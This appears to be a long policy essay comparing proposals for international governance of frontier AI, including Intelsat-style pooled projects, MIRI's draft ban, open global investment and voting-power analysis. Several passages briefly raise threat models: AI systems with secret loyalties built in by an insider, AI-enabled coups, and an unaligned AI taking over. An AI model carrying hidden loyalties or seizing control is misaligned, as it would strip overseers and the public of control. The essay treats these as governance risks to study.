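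Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers the rival project, which could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Even if it never caught up, it would take chips and people from the American project and slow that project relative to China's. But Japan and South Korea also rely on American protection, and Belfield doubts that they could replace it. Funding is also a problem. Belfield cites a reported European proposal to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, but expects a leading model's data centre in 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

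Timing weakens the allies' threats further, because they would be most willing to embargo chipmaking equipment when the embargo had the least time to work. MacAskill expects countries to take bigger risks if they believe an intelligence explosion is near, because they could lose all their power to whoever gets there first. But an embargo works slowly. Factories can keep using the machines they have, and developers can keep using their chips until, as Belfield notes, newer generations make them uncompetitive.

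MacAskill answers that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. Forethought adds that this was true of Intelsat. The Europeans considered threatening to build their own satellite system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated the best deal they could. But the United States had committed to an international system before consulting any of them. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, which a system imposed by one country would have undermined. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory.

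Intelsat therefore shows that a dominant state may share a project if sharing serves its own purposes. It is much weaker evidence that allies can force such a state to share. In late 2026, there was no sign that Washington had an equally strong reason to share AI development. In October, the United States and 16 other countries, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, endorsed the Kyoto Vision, an American-led declaration on using "super intelligence" in science. The declaration covers research institutions, the use of AI in research, and scientific talent, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The United States was willing to lead a coalition on AI, but this one did not require it to share control of its frontier models.

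### The argument for unequal votes

American bargaining power might make unequal votes necessary, but it doesn't show that they are desirable. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) also give reasons of principle for them. They ask how the first AGI project should be run if it might become powerful enough to govern the world in effect, and they say they hold their conclusions only weakly.

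They reject one vote per country because it would give people in small states far more power than people in large ones. They estimate that around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. That number is too high if they mean members of the United Nations, since a country would need fewer than about 3.4 million people to have that much, and only roughly 60 members are that small. But the objection hardly depends on the exact number, because Icelanders would still have several hundred times as much voting power per person as Americans.

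Allocating votes by population would solve that problem, but MacAskill and Hadshar think that after AGI a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. The fastest-growing country could then take over the project, so they want each country's voting weight to be fixed in advance. One reader of their post objected that the same worry applies inside any democracy, where the fastest-growing faction could take over the state. The objection suggests that rules about who counts as a citizen may matter more than how the project weights its votes.

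MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed weights could become badly out of proportion as populations changed. A more immediate difficulty is the size of the American weight. Fixing each country's weight at its share of today's population would avoid both the extra power of small states and the incentive for countries to increase their populations. Among the nine founders, this would give the United States about 45 per cent of the votes. MacAskill's design gives it 52 per cent of the whole project, more than three times as much as the other eight founders together. The arguments of principle support weighted voting, but an American share this large still rests on what the United States would accept.

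### Why only democracies?

MacAskill and Hadshar also prefer a coalition of democracies to a project governed by the whole world. They argue that a global project would require the United States to give up so much power that pressing for one might lead it to develop advanced AI on its own.

They also think the long-term gains from including everyone are fairly small. Most of those affected, such as future people, animals and perhaps digital minds, would have no vote either way. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while extending representation to the whole world multiplies it by less than a hundred more. This matters to them because more people bring a greater variety of moral views, and so a better chance that some of those in charge are thoughtful.

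By the same measure, however, expanding an American project to include all nine of MacAskill's founders is an even smaller step. It would raise the number of people represented from about 340 million to 760 million, a little more than double, whereas then including everyone else would multiply that number by about eleven. If the gain from including the rest of the world is small, the gain from including the allies is small too.

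A better reason for including allies is that several governments can stop one of them from turning the project into a dictatorship. In a simple model by MacAskill and Hadshar, the leader of any democracy has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian aims, and *n* leaders would have to cooperate to seize the project. The probability that they all have such aims is 0.2ⁿ, which is 20 per cent for one leader and 0.16 per cent for four.

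The calculation assumes that the leaders' aims are independent. If there were a 5 per cent chance that a political movement would bring authoritarians to power in every member country, the risk could not fall below 5 per cent, however many countries joined. The model also applies only to decisions that need several governments. For decisions that the United States could make with its own votes, *n* is one and the risk is still 20 per cent.

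Their most controversial argument is that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which, by their account, 64 per cent of people approved of rule by either a strong leader or the army. In the eight countries they think most likely to take part (MacAskill's founders without New Zealand), the figure was 31 per cent.

The survey appears to be the one in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew's headline figure is a median of 31 per cent across all 24 countries, which range from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India. The 64 per cent is probably an average weighted by population. India has about two fifths of the people in these countries, so it alone would account for about 35 of the 64 points.

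The typical country in the survey was therefore about as favourable to authoritarian rule as the proposed coalition. In two of the founders, the United States and the United Kingdom, support for it was slightly above the median, at 32 and 37 per cent according to The Independent. If anything, the figures are evidence against allocating votes by population, mainly because of India. They provide almost no evidence against one vote per country, at least among the 24 countries Pew surveyed, which did not include China or Russia.

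These answers are also weak evidence of how governments would behave in an international body. Pew asked people about governing their own country, and counted anyone who approved of either military rule or a strong leader free from parliament and courts. When it asked people what would improve their democracy, the share who proposed replacing it reached 1 per cent in only three countries.

### A chip agreement and an allied project

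Belfield arrives at a similar partnership through four institutions that would develop over years or decades. The first is national regulation, under which companies would tell their governments about planned frontier training runs and might later need approval for them. The second, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, would write common safety standards, check compliance and help spread the benefits of AI.

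A Secure Chips Agreement would then help enforce the agency's standards. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Belfield compares this to the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to states without safeguards. Only a few states would have to cooperate, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the essential steps in making these chips.

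By itself, the agreement is a tiered treaty under which only states with approved rules could buy chips and let their companies train frontier models. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call this an unfair divide, as they do with the NPT, and thinks countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Belfield counters that American export controls already divide the world, and that the agreement would at least give excluded states a way to qualify.

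The fourth institution, which goes beyond a tiered treaty, is a public-private partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. It would begin with a pilot project and grow if that succeeded. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Over time, this would leave private and national projects little choice but to join or work on smaller models, though governments would not ban them. The partnership could pass its older chips on to licensed companies and agencies in member countries.

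Belfield's plan could thus end in something close to a pooled monopoly without a legal ban on building advanced AI. It would also reduce the problem that Emery-Xu and colleagues saw in non-proliferation, where the privileged states keep racing one another. The allies would stop competing among themselves but would still compete with China, which Belfield would exclude because of the risk of espionage.

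| | Tiered treaty | Belfield's plan | MacAskill's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops others | A legal ban on states that are not exempt | Refusal to sell them advanced chips | A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, with loss of AI trade for states that reject it |
| Who builds | Exempt states or their companies, separately | Companies in approved states, then increasingly one allied project | One project, through hired companies |
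| Who decides | Each exempt state for itself | The United States, after consulting its allies | The United States on most matters; major decisions need allied support |
| China's position | Depends on the treaty | Outside the project, perhaps with separate agreements on inspection | May buy shares but is not a founder |

Belfield's partnership is even less equal than MacAskill's. Belfield thinks the United States would probably reject any voting system in which it could be outvoted, so allies would be informed and consulted but have no formal right to decide. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that paid more received more technology and earlier access. Belfield still expects allies to have influence, because they could object or withdraw.

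Withdrawal is a strong threat only while the allies still have something the project needs. Belfield mentions that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States denied them access to the atomic bomb after the war. An ally that had already paid its share and supplied its chips could be shut out in the same way, especially because Belfield would put the main computing clusters in the United States.

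Belfield also compares the allied project with a private and a purely national one, and ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding harmful races and preventing misuse, and second for security. It ranks last for feasibility, the quality MacAskill values most. The two rankings are compatible, because MacAskill claims that such a project is more feasible than one led by the UN. But Belfield's ranking implies that even a partnership in which the United States keeps the final say would be harder to achieve than letting the United States or its companies carry on alone.

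## The case against one developer: a ban for all, or power kept divided

MAGIC, Belfield's partnership and MacAskill's project would have different owners, but each would keep building more advanced AI. Some opponents think nobody should do so yet, because nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control. Others are more afraid of whoever owns the AI than of the AI itself, and would rather keep several developers than have one with no equal. The two groups also disagree with each other. Those who want a ban worry that several developers can mean a race, and those who fear concentrated power worry that a ban needs someone strong enough to enforce it.

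### A halt that could last decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has published the full text of a possible ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider a joint global project as an alternative but reject it because they think nobody knows how to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A joint project could slow down, but it would still lack that knowledge. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers have solved the problem, which could take decades.

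The draft sets the same limit as MAGIC, 10²⁴ FLOP, but does not create a laboratory that may exceed it. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval and monitoring. Existing models stay in use, since many are free to download and nobody could recall the copies, but developers may use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. The draft also counts operations in every number format, which closes the loophole in Miotti's 2023 treaty.

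Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the owner of a smaller cluster could hardly exceed it in secret.

Better methods would erode the draft's limit on training compute, as they would MAGIC's. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, training that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, below even the level at which inspectors start to look. In its most intrusive part, the draft therefore bans research that would lead to more capable general AI. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, rewarding whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the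 skills to do this research, so a ban that treats all states alike would fall very heavily on a small number of people.

The draft may also have come too late. Scher and colleagues warn that the halt must begin before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or one that could do much of AI research itself. After that, inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models, but the draft concentrates on training. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because it could carry out cyberattacks. A treaty signed now might need stricter controls than the 2025 draft.

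### A ban that two governments would run

Every state would give up the same right under MIRI's draft, but two states would run the treaty. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would set policy by consensus, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a technical agency. Either member could veto the agency's decisions. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, so a Brazilian university could not train a medium-sized model if either refused. The council could invite other governments to join its discussions and might later admit more members.

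The agency could also allow runs above the limit for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, again subject to the two vetoes. The United States and China would therefore control the exceptions to a rule that binds everyone. But neither could exempt itself without the other's agreement, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states need nobody's permission to keep their weapons.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on practical grounds. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a joint pause without global enforcement would gain a couple of years. The two countries therefore have to agree with each other and then restrain everyone else. Amadori and others recommend starting instead with a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence.

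States that stayed outside MIRI's treaty would lose access to advanced chips. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could try diplomacy and sanctions first, then disrupt the project by other means. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour likewise expect to need an "expensive combination of carrots and sticks". A ban therefore also concentrates power in the governments that control the chip supply and decide when a violation justifies force.

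Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument is stronger against private companies than against a pooled monopoly, where several governments would share control. Supporters of a ban also reply that its enforcer could only stop other people's work. A monopoly developer would need the same inspectors and sanctions, and would also have the most capable AI in the world.

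### Does Miotti still want a joint developer?

Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal in 2023 and backed another joint laboratory in 2024, now campaigns only for the ban. The June 2026 article calls on the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate a treaty whose members would use export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. It proposes no international developer. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in September, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot".

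But Miotti has not ruled out a joint developer. In an online comment about what should follow a ban, Miotti wrote that it was "unclear to us" whether the work would eventually include developing superintelligence safely, under adequate institutions and just processes, but that a globally enforced ban has to come first either way. The joint laboratory, once central to the plan, is now a question for later. The order has changed less, since *A Narrow Path* also put a 20-year halt before the most advanced work.

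The needs of a campaign may explain some of the change. Miotti and colleagues write that their messages deal only with the risk of extinction, which most politicians they meet have never heard anyone explain. They put the chance of winning an international ban at about 10 per cent with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30 per cent with $500 million.

A ban without a joint developer also changes what states get in return for giving up the race. MAGIC offered them new medicines and a share of profits, whereas a ban offers safety and the continued use of existing AI. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building something that could wipe out humanity. A government that believes this needs no other incentive, but one that puts the risk near zero would see only lost growth, even if every other country lost it too.

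### A joint project as the way out of a ban

MIRI's draft leaves room for a pooled monopoly to follow a universal ban, so the two are not necessarily alternatives. The draft would keep restrictions in place until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for recognising that point "may include" a years-long record of success in alignment research, scientific agreement about the methods, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution.

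Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper for a July workshop in Seoul, examines what should count as a reason to relax a ban. It treats the joint project as a necessary condition in MIRI's plan, though the draft's wording is weaker. The paper grades each possible condition on how accurately it tracks the danger, how easily governments can verify it, how much sovereignty it preserves and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A joint project gets a high grade for verification, a medium one for accuracy and low ones for sovereignty and precedent.

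Finke sees advantages in such a project. Former competitors could decide together how much effort to put into safety, and states could keep restricting the project as needed. But it would take perhaps unprecedented coordination, and it could become "a powerful entity in comparison to a single signatory state". The worry is that few governments would want to create anything so strong, so they might never meet the condition for lifting the ban, and it would continue after it had served its purpose. If the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the ban in force by staying away.

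Finke recommends a five-year agreement instead, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke adds that a designated group of members might make the decision if agreement among all of them looked too unlikely. That would avoid a deadlock but bring back two classes of state.

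Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has a more basic objection to temporary bans. According to Marketing AI Institute, he asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. Some approved institution would have to build it, and that institution would belong to governments that already have armies and police. If Ball is right, a ban that ends only with proof of safety commits its members to a pooled monopoly from the start.

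Scher and colleagues could answer that researchers can gather evidence for years on weaker systems below the limit. But they also expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced capability levels. That evidence might then never be enough, and governments would have to choose between a permanent ban and the single developer they had hoped to avoid.

### When a developer could become a government

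Other opponents worry about what happens if the project succeeds. MacAskill and Hadshar favour an international project, but their account of how powerful it could become is also one of the best reasons to fear it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the full argument. If alignment succeeds, someone must decide what the AI should obey, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If a large intelligence explosion also turns AGI into superintelligence quickly, and nobody outside the project acts in time to stop it, the board could decide what happens to the rest of the world.

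Forethought suggests, while calling these possibilities speculative, that such a project could automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and sabotage anyone who tried to catch up. The project might also hand power back to governments, but only if it chose to.

Any of the three premises could be false. If alignment fails, the AI itself may take over, and the division of votes will hardly matter. If bottlenecks slow progress, competitors may catch up and governments may have time to adjust. Other countries could also use threats like those MacAskill lists to gain access to the model weights. If each premise had an even chance of being true and the three were independent, the probability that all of them hold would be one in eight. With the same odds, the actual probability would be somewhat higher, because the premises are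 not independent. A larger intelligence explosion also gives other countries less time to react.

Pooling makes it harder for anyone outside to react. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely developer to become a world government, since its own government can watch it and take it over. A single country's project has no such authority above it, but other countries may still be able to threaten it. A coalition has more military power and fewer adversaries, and it may include the whole supply chain for chips. A pooled monopoly would also forbid everyone else to build a comparable system, which would let its developer pause safely but would remove the rivals who might have restrained it.

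Every voting rule would matter more in a project that controlled superintelligence, because an outvoted country would have nowhere else to go. A country that loses a vote in an ordinary international organisation can usually leave, and several countries launched satellites outside Intelsat. The most important vote might be on whose orders the AI must follow, because the winners could use the result to get their way in every later vote. Designers could make the AI refuse certain orders whoever gave them, but Forethought expects that, by default, the board would have the last word on changing those instructions too.

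Countries outside the project might be frightened enough to steal the model weights, cut corners on safety or attack. Forethought therefore recommends giving them major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. The project could provide the benefits, but its assurances would be harder to believe, because the argument assumes nobody could make it keep its word.

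### Why good behaviour might not be enough

Fair votes between states would not determine who controls the project from inside. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people seize control of a state, because they would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. They warn about AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the strongest models. MAGIC's small, screened research group would have such access. Its members would come from many countries, which should make a conspiracy harder to organise, but one skilled insider might be enough to build hidden loyalties into the AI.

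In 2024, Davidson and Hadshar asked whether the West should merge its AGI efforts into one project. They tentatively concluded that it should not, mainly because a merger would concentrate power. They thought its effects on racing and security could go either way. One concern was that a single Western project might intensify the race with China. A worldwide monopoly would remove that concern if China joined and kept to the ban, but it would concentrate power even further.

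Republican political philosophers (named after the Roman republic, not the American party) would not be satisfied by an assurance from supporters of pooling that a well-run body would never turn its power against its members. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. An enslaved person with a kind master may live comfortably, but only as long as the master stays kind. Pettit calls this domination, and has extended the idea to relations between states.

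On this view, a country that received every medicine MAGIC had promised would still have a complaint if it could do nothing when the consortium changed its policy, and no amount of benefits could make up for that. The argument does not rule out every monopoly, though. Pettit accepts that a state may coerce its citizens if they share equally in controlling it, so members of a pooled monopoly might have no complaint if they could restrain it without relying on its goodwill.

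Having several developers doesn't solve the problem by itself either. A country that gets its AI from three American companies may be at the mercy of all three and of the government that regulates them. Switching between companies protects it against a price rise but not against an American export ban.

### Would shares be more equal than votes?

In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on ordinary property law to protect a widely owned AGI company. Its shareholders would include rich and powerful people in many countries, pension funds and foreign governments, all of whom would have a reason to oppose a government takeover. The company and its host government would each have considerable power, so neither would control the project alone.

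Bostrom measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when a few people have everything. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96, because nearly 96 per cent of people would have no stake. Bostrom guesses that the coefficient for global share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly more equal than an American project.

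The same measure applies to votes between states if each government's votes count as shared equally among its people. MacAskill's nine founders, before anyone else bought in, would score about 0.94, which is slightly less equal than shares. One vote for each UN member would score just under 0.8 at current populations, even though it gives people in small countries like Iceland far more voting power than people in large ones. So shares are probably more equal than votes in an American-led partnership but less equal than votes in a body open to every state.

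A dictator may vote on behalf of millions of people who have no influence over that vote, whereas some of those people could buy shares themselves. But shares need not carry equal votes. In Bostrom's example, Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000. Anyone might buy Class A, while the other classes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI, with Class C going to key founders. If 1 per cent of the shares were Class C and the rest Class A, the owners of that 1 per cent would cast about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative, and he would like both votes and profits to be widely shared.

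Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. Governments and charities could buy shares for those who can't afford them, and taxes on the profits would pay for public services. But most of the tax on an American company would go to the United States, and Bostrom gives this as a reason other countries might prefer an organisation like Intelsat.

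To protect foreign shareholders from the host government, Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and giving a group of governments keys much like those Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. American data centres would stop working unless enough of those governments kept sending approval. This could be a strong safeguard, but it is also a system of voting by states. Someone would have to choose which governments got keys and how many approvals were enough, so open investment would not avoid the question of state votes.

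### Can several developers avoid a race?

Open investment keeps power divided between developers only if there is more than one company, and Bostrom takes no position on how many there should be. In the single-company version, the United States might license one firm and suppress its rivals, creating a privately owned monopoly. With more than one company, the race between them would continue.

Bostrom hopes that countries would race less urgently against a company they partly owned. But he accepts that shares would not be enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, and that China might close its projects more readily for an intergovernmental body than for an American company. If so, a pooled monopoly has an advantage that open investment can't easily match.

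People who want several developers therefore need another way to slow them down. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay whose six authors, including Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, want superintelligence to be developed over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. A common speed limit would not by itself require the companies to merge or any government to give up its own developers.

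It would still need an enforcer, whose job might be harder than under a ban. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted progress from progress that was too fast, in laboratories that all had the chips and staff to speed up. Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning about cheating under a cap applies here too. A developer that suspected a rival of cheating would have to decide whether to wait for the inspectors or start cheating as well.

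## Who has a say: members, votes and outsiders

Most of the proposals for a shared developer have no voting rule. The MAGIC proposal leaves it out, and Belfield would consult allies without giving them a vote. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is the exception. It gives a percentage for every class of shareholder, so readers can work out who could decide what. A country's percentage is often a poor measure of its influence.

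### How a country can have votes and no power

In 1958 the six founders of the European Economic Community gave France, Italy and West Germany four votes each in their council, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Many decisions needed 12 of these 17 votes. Until new members joined in 1973, Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome of these decisions, even though it had some 40 times as many votes per person as West Germany. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so any group of them had either at least 12, which was enough without Luxembourg, or at most 10, which was too few even with it.

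The American lawyer John Banzhaf published a way to measure this kind of power in 1965. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would not have enough votes to win without it. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of winning coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

Suppose that A has 40 votes, B has 30, C has 20 and D has 10, and that a decision needs 51.

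| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | None |

A is critical five times, B and C three times each, and D once, so their indices are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. C has the same power as B despite having ten fewer votes. If A bought 11 votes from B, it would have 51 votes and an index of 1, and the other three would have no power.

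The index is based only on the voting rules. It treats every coalition as equally likely, although allies tend to vote together, and it leaves out what a member can get by threatening to leave.

### What 52 per cent decides

MacAskill would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity and its eight allied co-founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would share a reserved 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity and ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block any of them alone. On those decisions it would have a Banzhaf index, a measure of how often a member's vote can change the outcome, of 1. Each of the eight allies would have an index of 0, although together they would contribute $150 billion to a trillion-dollar training run.

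How much this matters depends on which decisions are ordinary. The draft treaty that Forethought published with the plan lists nine major decisions, including which company to hire, what rules the AI must follow, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and how to amend the treaty. The list omits the project's powers to change the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and to approve a member's training run above it, so a simple majority would apparently be enough for both.

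The United States could therefore lower the limit for everyone else and then let an American company exceed it, as long as the company accepted the plan's checks on automated AI research. This is probably an oversight, and adding two items to the list would fix it. But it shows how unequal votes can again allow some developers to do what others may not.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The other shareholders can never have more than 48 per cent, so the United States always has a veto. Its allies have one as well only if two thirds of the founders must also agree, a condition that appears in MacAskill's summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty. Two thirds means six of the nine founders, so any four could block a decision.

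Without it, the United States might not need its allies at all. Before anyone else buys equity, the founders hold 67 per cent of the total, and the United States holds 52 of those 67 points, or 78 per cent. If the reserved 10 per cent also carried votes, the US share would still be 67.5 per cent, just over two thirds. Companies cannot vote, so the United States would keep sole control of major decisions until other governments had bought more than one of the 23 points for sale, or more than 11 if the reserved equity carried no votes.

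The draft is unclear about whether the reserved equity carries votes. Votes are proportional to equity and only companies are denied them, which suggests that the reserved equity does carry votes. But the draft also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member.

The draft is also unclear about what the two thirds is a fraction of. If it means two thirds of all equity, including unsold shares, the founders' 67 per cent barely meets the threshold. Any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could then block a decision by refusing to vote for it. Depending on the reading, the clause could give the United States complete control of major decisions or give almost every founder a veto.

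The founders' condition gives a result in between. If only the founders vote and the American share alone passes the two-thirds test, a major decision needs the United States and at least five allies. The United States is critical in all 93 such coalitions, and each ally is critical in the 35 that include it and exactly four other allies. That gives the United States an index of 25 per cent and each ally about 9 per cent.

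These figures probably overstate the allies' influence. If the other four Five Eyes countries usually voted with the United States, it would need the support of only one more founder to pass a decision. Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could block a decision only if all four withheld their support.

Some founding countries could also lack a seat on the board of governors. MacAskill reserves seats for countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, but does not say how the eight allies would divide their 15 per cent. If they divided it by population, the Netherlands would have about 0.6 per cent and no seat, even though it would be invited because of ASML.

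Countries that join later would have even less power. If governments bought all 23 points of equity on sale, and the reserved equity carried votes, everyone outside the founding group would together have 33 per cent of the vote. That is a third of a point too little to block a major decision that the nine founders supported. China could buy all the equity on sale, paying $230 billion of a trillion-dollar run, and get a share of the profits and a seat on the board. But even with every other non-founder on its side, it would need at least one founder's help to block anything.

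### India's one per cent

Half of the reserved 10 per cent would go to countries in equal shares, and half in proportion to population. If all 184 UN members outside the founding group qualified, each would get about 0.027 per cent from the equal half. India, with roughly a fifth of these countries' people, would get another 0.98 per cent from the population half, for a total of about 1 per cent.

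The United States would have about 220 times as much equity per person as India. India could not close that gap by buying more, because it would need more than twice the equity in the entire project to match the American figure.

The comparison is a little unfair, since American taxpayers or investors would pay for the American share and India would get its share free. On a trillion-dollar run, India's share would be worth about $10 billion at cost, or $7 per person, and the American share about $1,500 per person. The gap would grow if the project succeeded. If it one day earned $10 trillion a year, India's share would come to about $70 per person and the American share to about $15,000.

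Because of the equal half, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get nearly 18 times as much equity per person as the United States. Dividing the whole 10 per cent by population would roughly double India's share and leave Tuvalu with almost nothing. Payments would then be more equal between people but less equal between states, so an objector who cares about sovereign equality might prefer the original formula.

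Because the reserved amount is fixed, whenever one country fails to qualify, the rest receive more. If China lost its good standing, India's share would rise from about 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. A country with a free share would therefore have a small financial reason to welcome another country's exclusion.

### The terms for countries outside

To be in good standing, a country that does not join must show that it has not tried to train a model above the limit without permission, and must not have launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, the project would give it part of the profits, let it buy access to some models and trade in AI products, and promise it a fair share of newly valuable resources. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. A country that refused these terms would get none of these benefits, and members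 would exclude it from all AI-related trade.

No country would have to accept, but refusing could become very expensive. Once many industries used AGI, "AI-related trade" might cover most trade. An outsider would then live under a limit that it had never voted on and that the project could lower at any time.

The promise about sovereignty is an odd benefit to offer, because the UN Charter already forbids every member to threaten or use force against another state's political independence. If only countries in good standing receive the promise, the others might reasonably worry that the project would threaten their sovereignty.

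The limit on training would be the same for every country, but many could not get near it because they would lack the chips. The draft gives members the right to buy frontier chips, meaning Nvidia's H100 or better, but does not give that right to outsiders in good standing. An outsider that obeyed the limit could still be unable to buy the chips for a much smaller, legal training run. It would have to use chips it already owned or find a supplier outside the project, perhaps in China.

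Whether a country is in good standing is a major decision, so it needs two thirds of the votes. The draft does not specify whether it takes that majority to grant good standing or to remove it. In the first case, the United States can keep any country out, and in the second, it can protect a friendly country that breaks the rules.

MacAskill could answer that few of these countries can train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, so most would receive free equity for giving up something they were not about to do. A country that dislikes the terms could also join if it were willing to invest and follow the rules, since turning it away would take a two-thirds vote. It would get chips and a larger share of the profits, but only the United States would have a vote that could change an ordinary decision.

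The original Intelsat treated outsiders better. Countries that did not join could still lease channels, as Slotten notes in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* (2015). The permanent treaty, reprinted in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), required that all customers be charged the same rate for the same type of use. Even the Soviet Union used the system without being a member, according to the American diplomat Abbott Washburn in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985).

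The rule on equal charges protected even countries with no votes. "Intelsat for AGI" includes no such rule, though MacAskill could easily add one. But a rule like this lasts only as long as the strongest members are willing to pay for it. Forethought reports that competition later forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and the rule required the same cuts in poor countries, where prices would otherwise have been much higher. That was one reason rich members stopped supporting the organisation, which became a private company in 2001.

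### How Intelsat shared out its votes

The United States began with 61 per cent of Intelsat's votes in 1964, according to the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Britain came next with 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany had 6.1 per cent each. (Forethought gives the US share as 60.1 per cent, but the treaty's 19 quotas add up to 100 only if it is 61.)

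Negotiators based the quotas on expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. As Forethought points out, this increased the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The treaty limited the combined quotas of later members to 17 per cent. The founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room for them, but the American quota could not fall below about 50.6 per cent.

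The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone, as it could in MacAskill's plan. On 14 important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellites, it needed another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at least some European countries had to agree.

After 60 days without agreement, however, the requirement for several of the most urgent decisions dropped from 12.5 points to 8.5, exactly the combined quota of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them if the other three sided with Washington. The United States had gained power by choosing other members, without increasing its own vote. Forethought notes that it had insisted on bringing those three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

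In practice, Intelsat's governing committee made most decisions unanimously. The Americans may have taken their partners' views seriously, or the partners may have seen no point in voting against a country with a majority.

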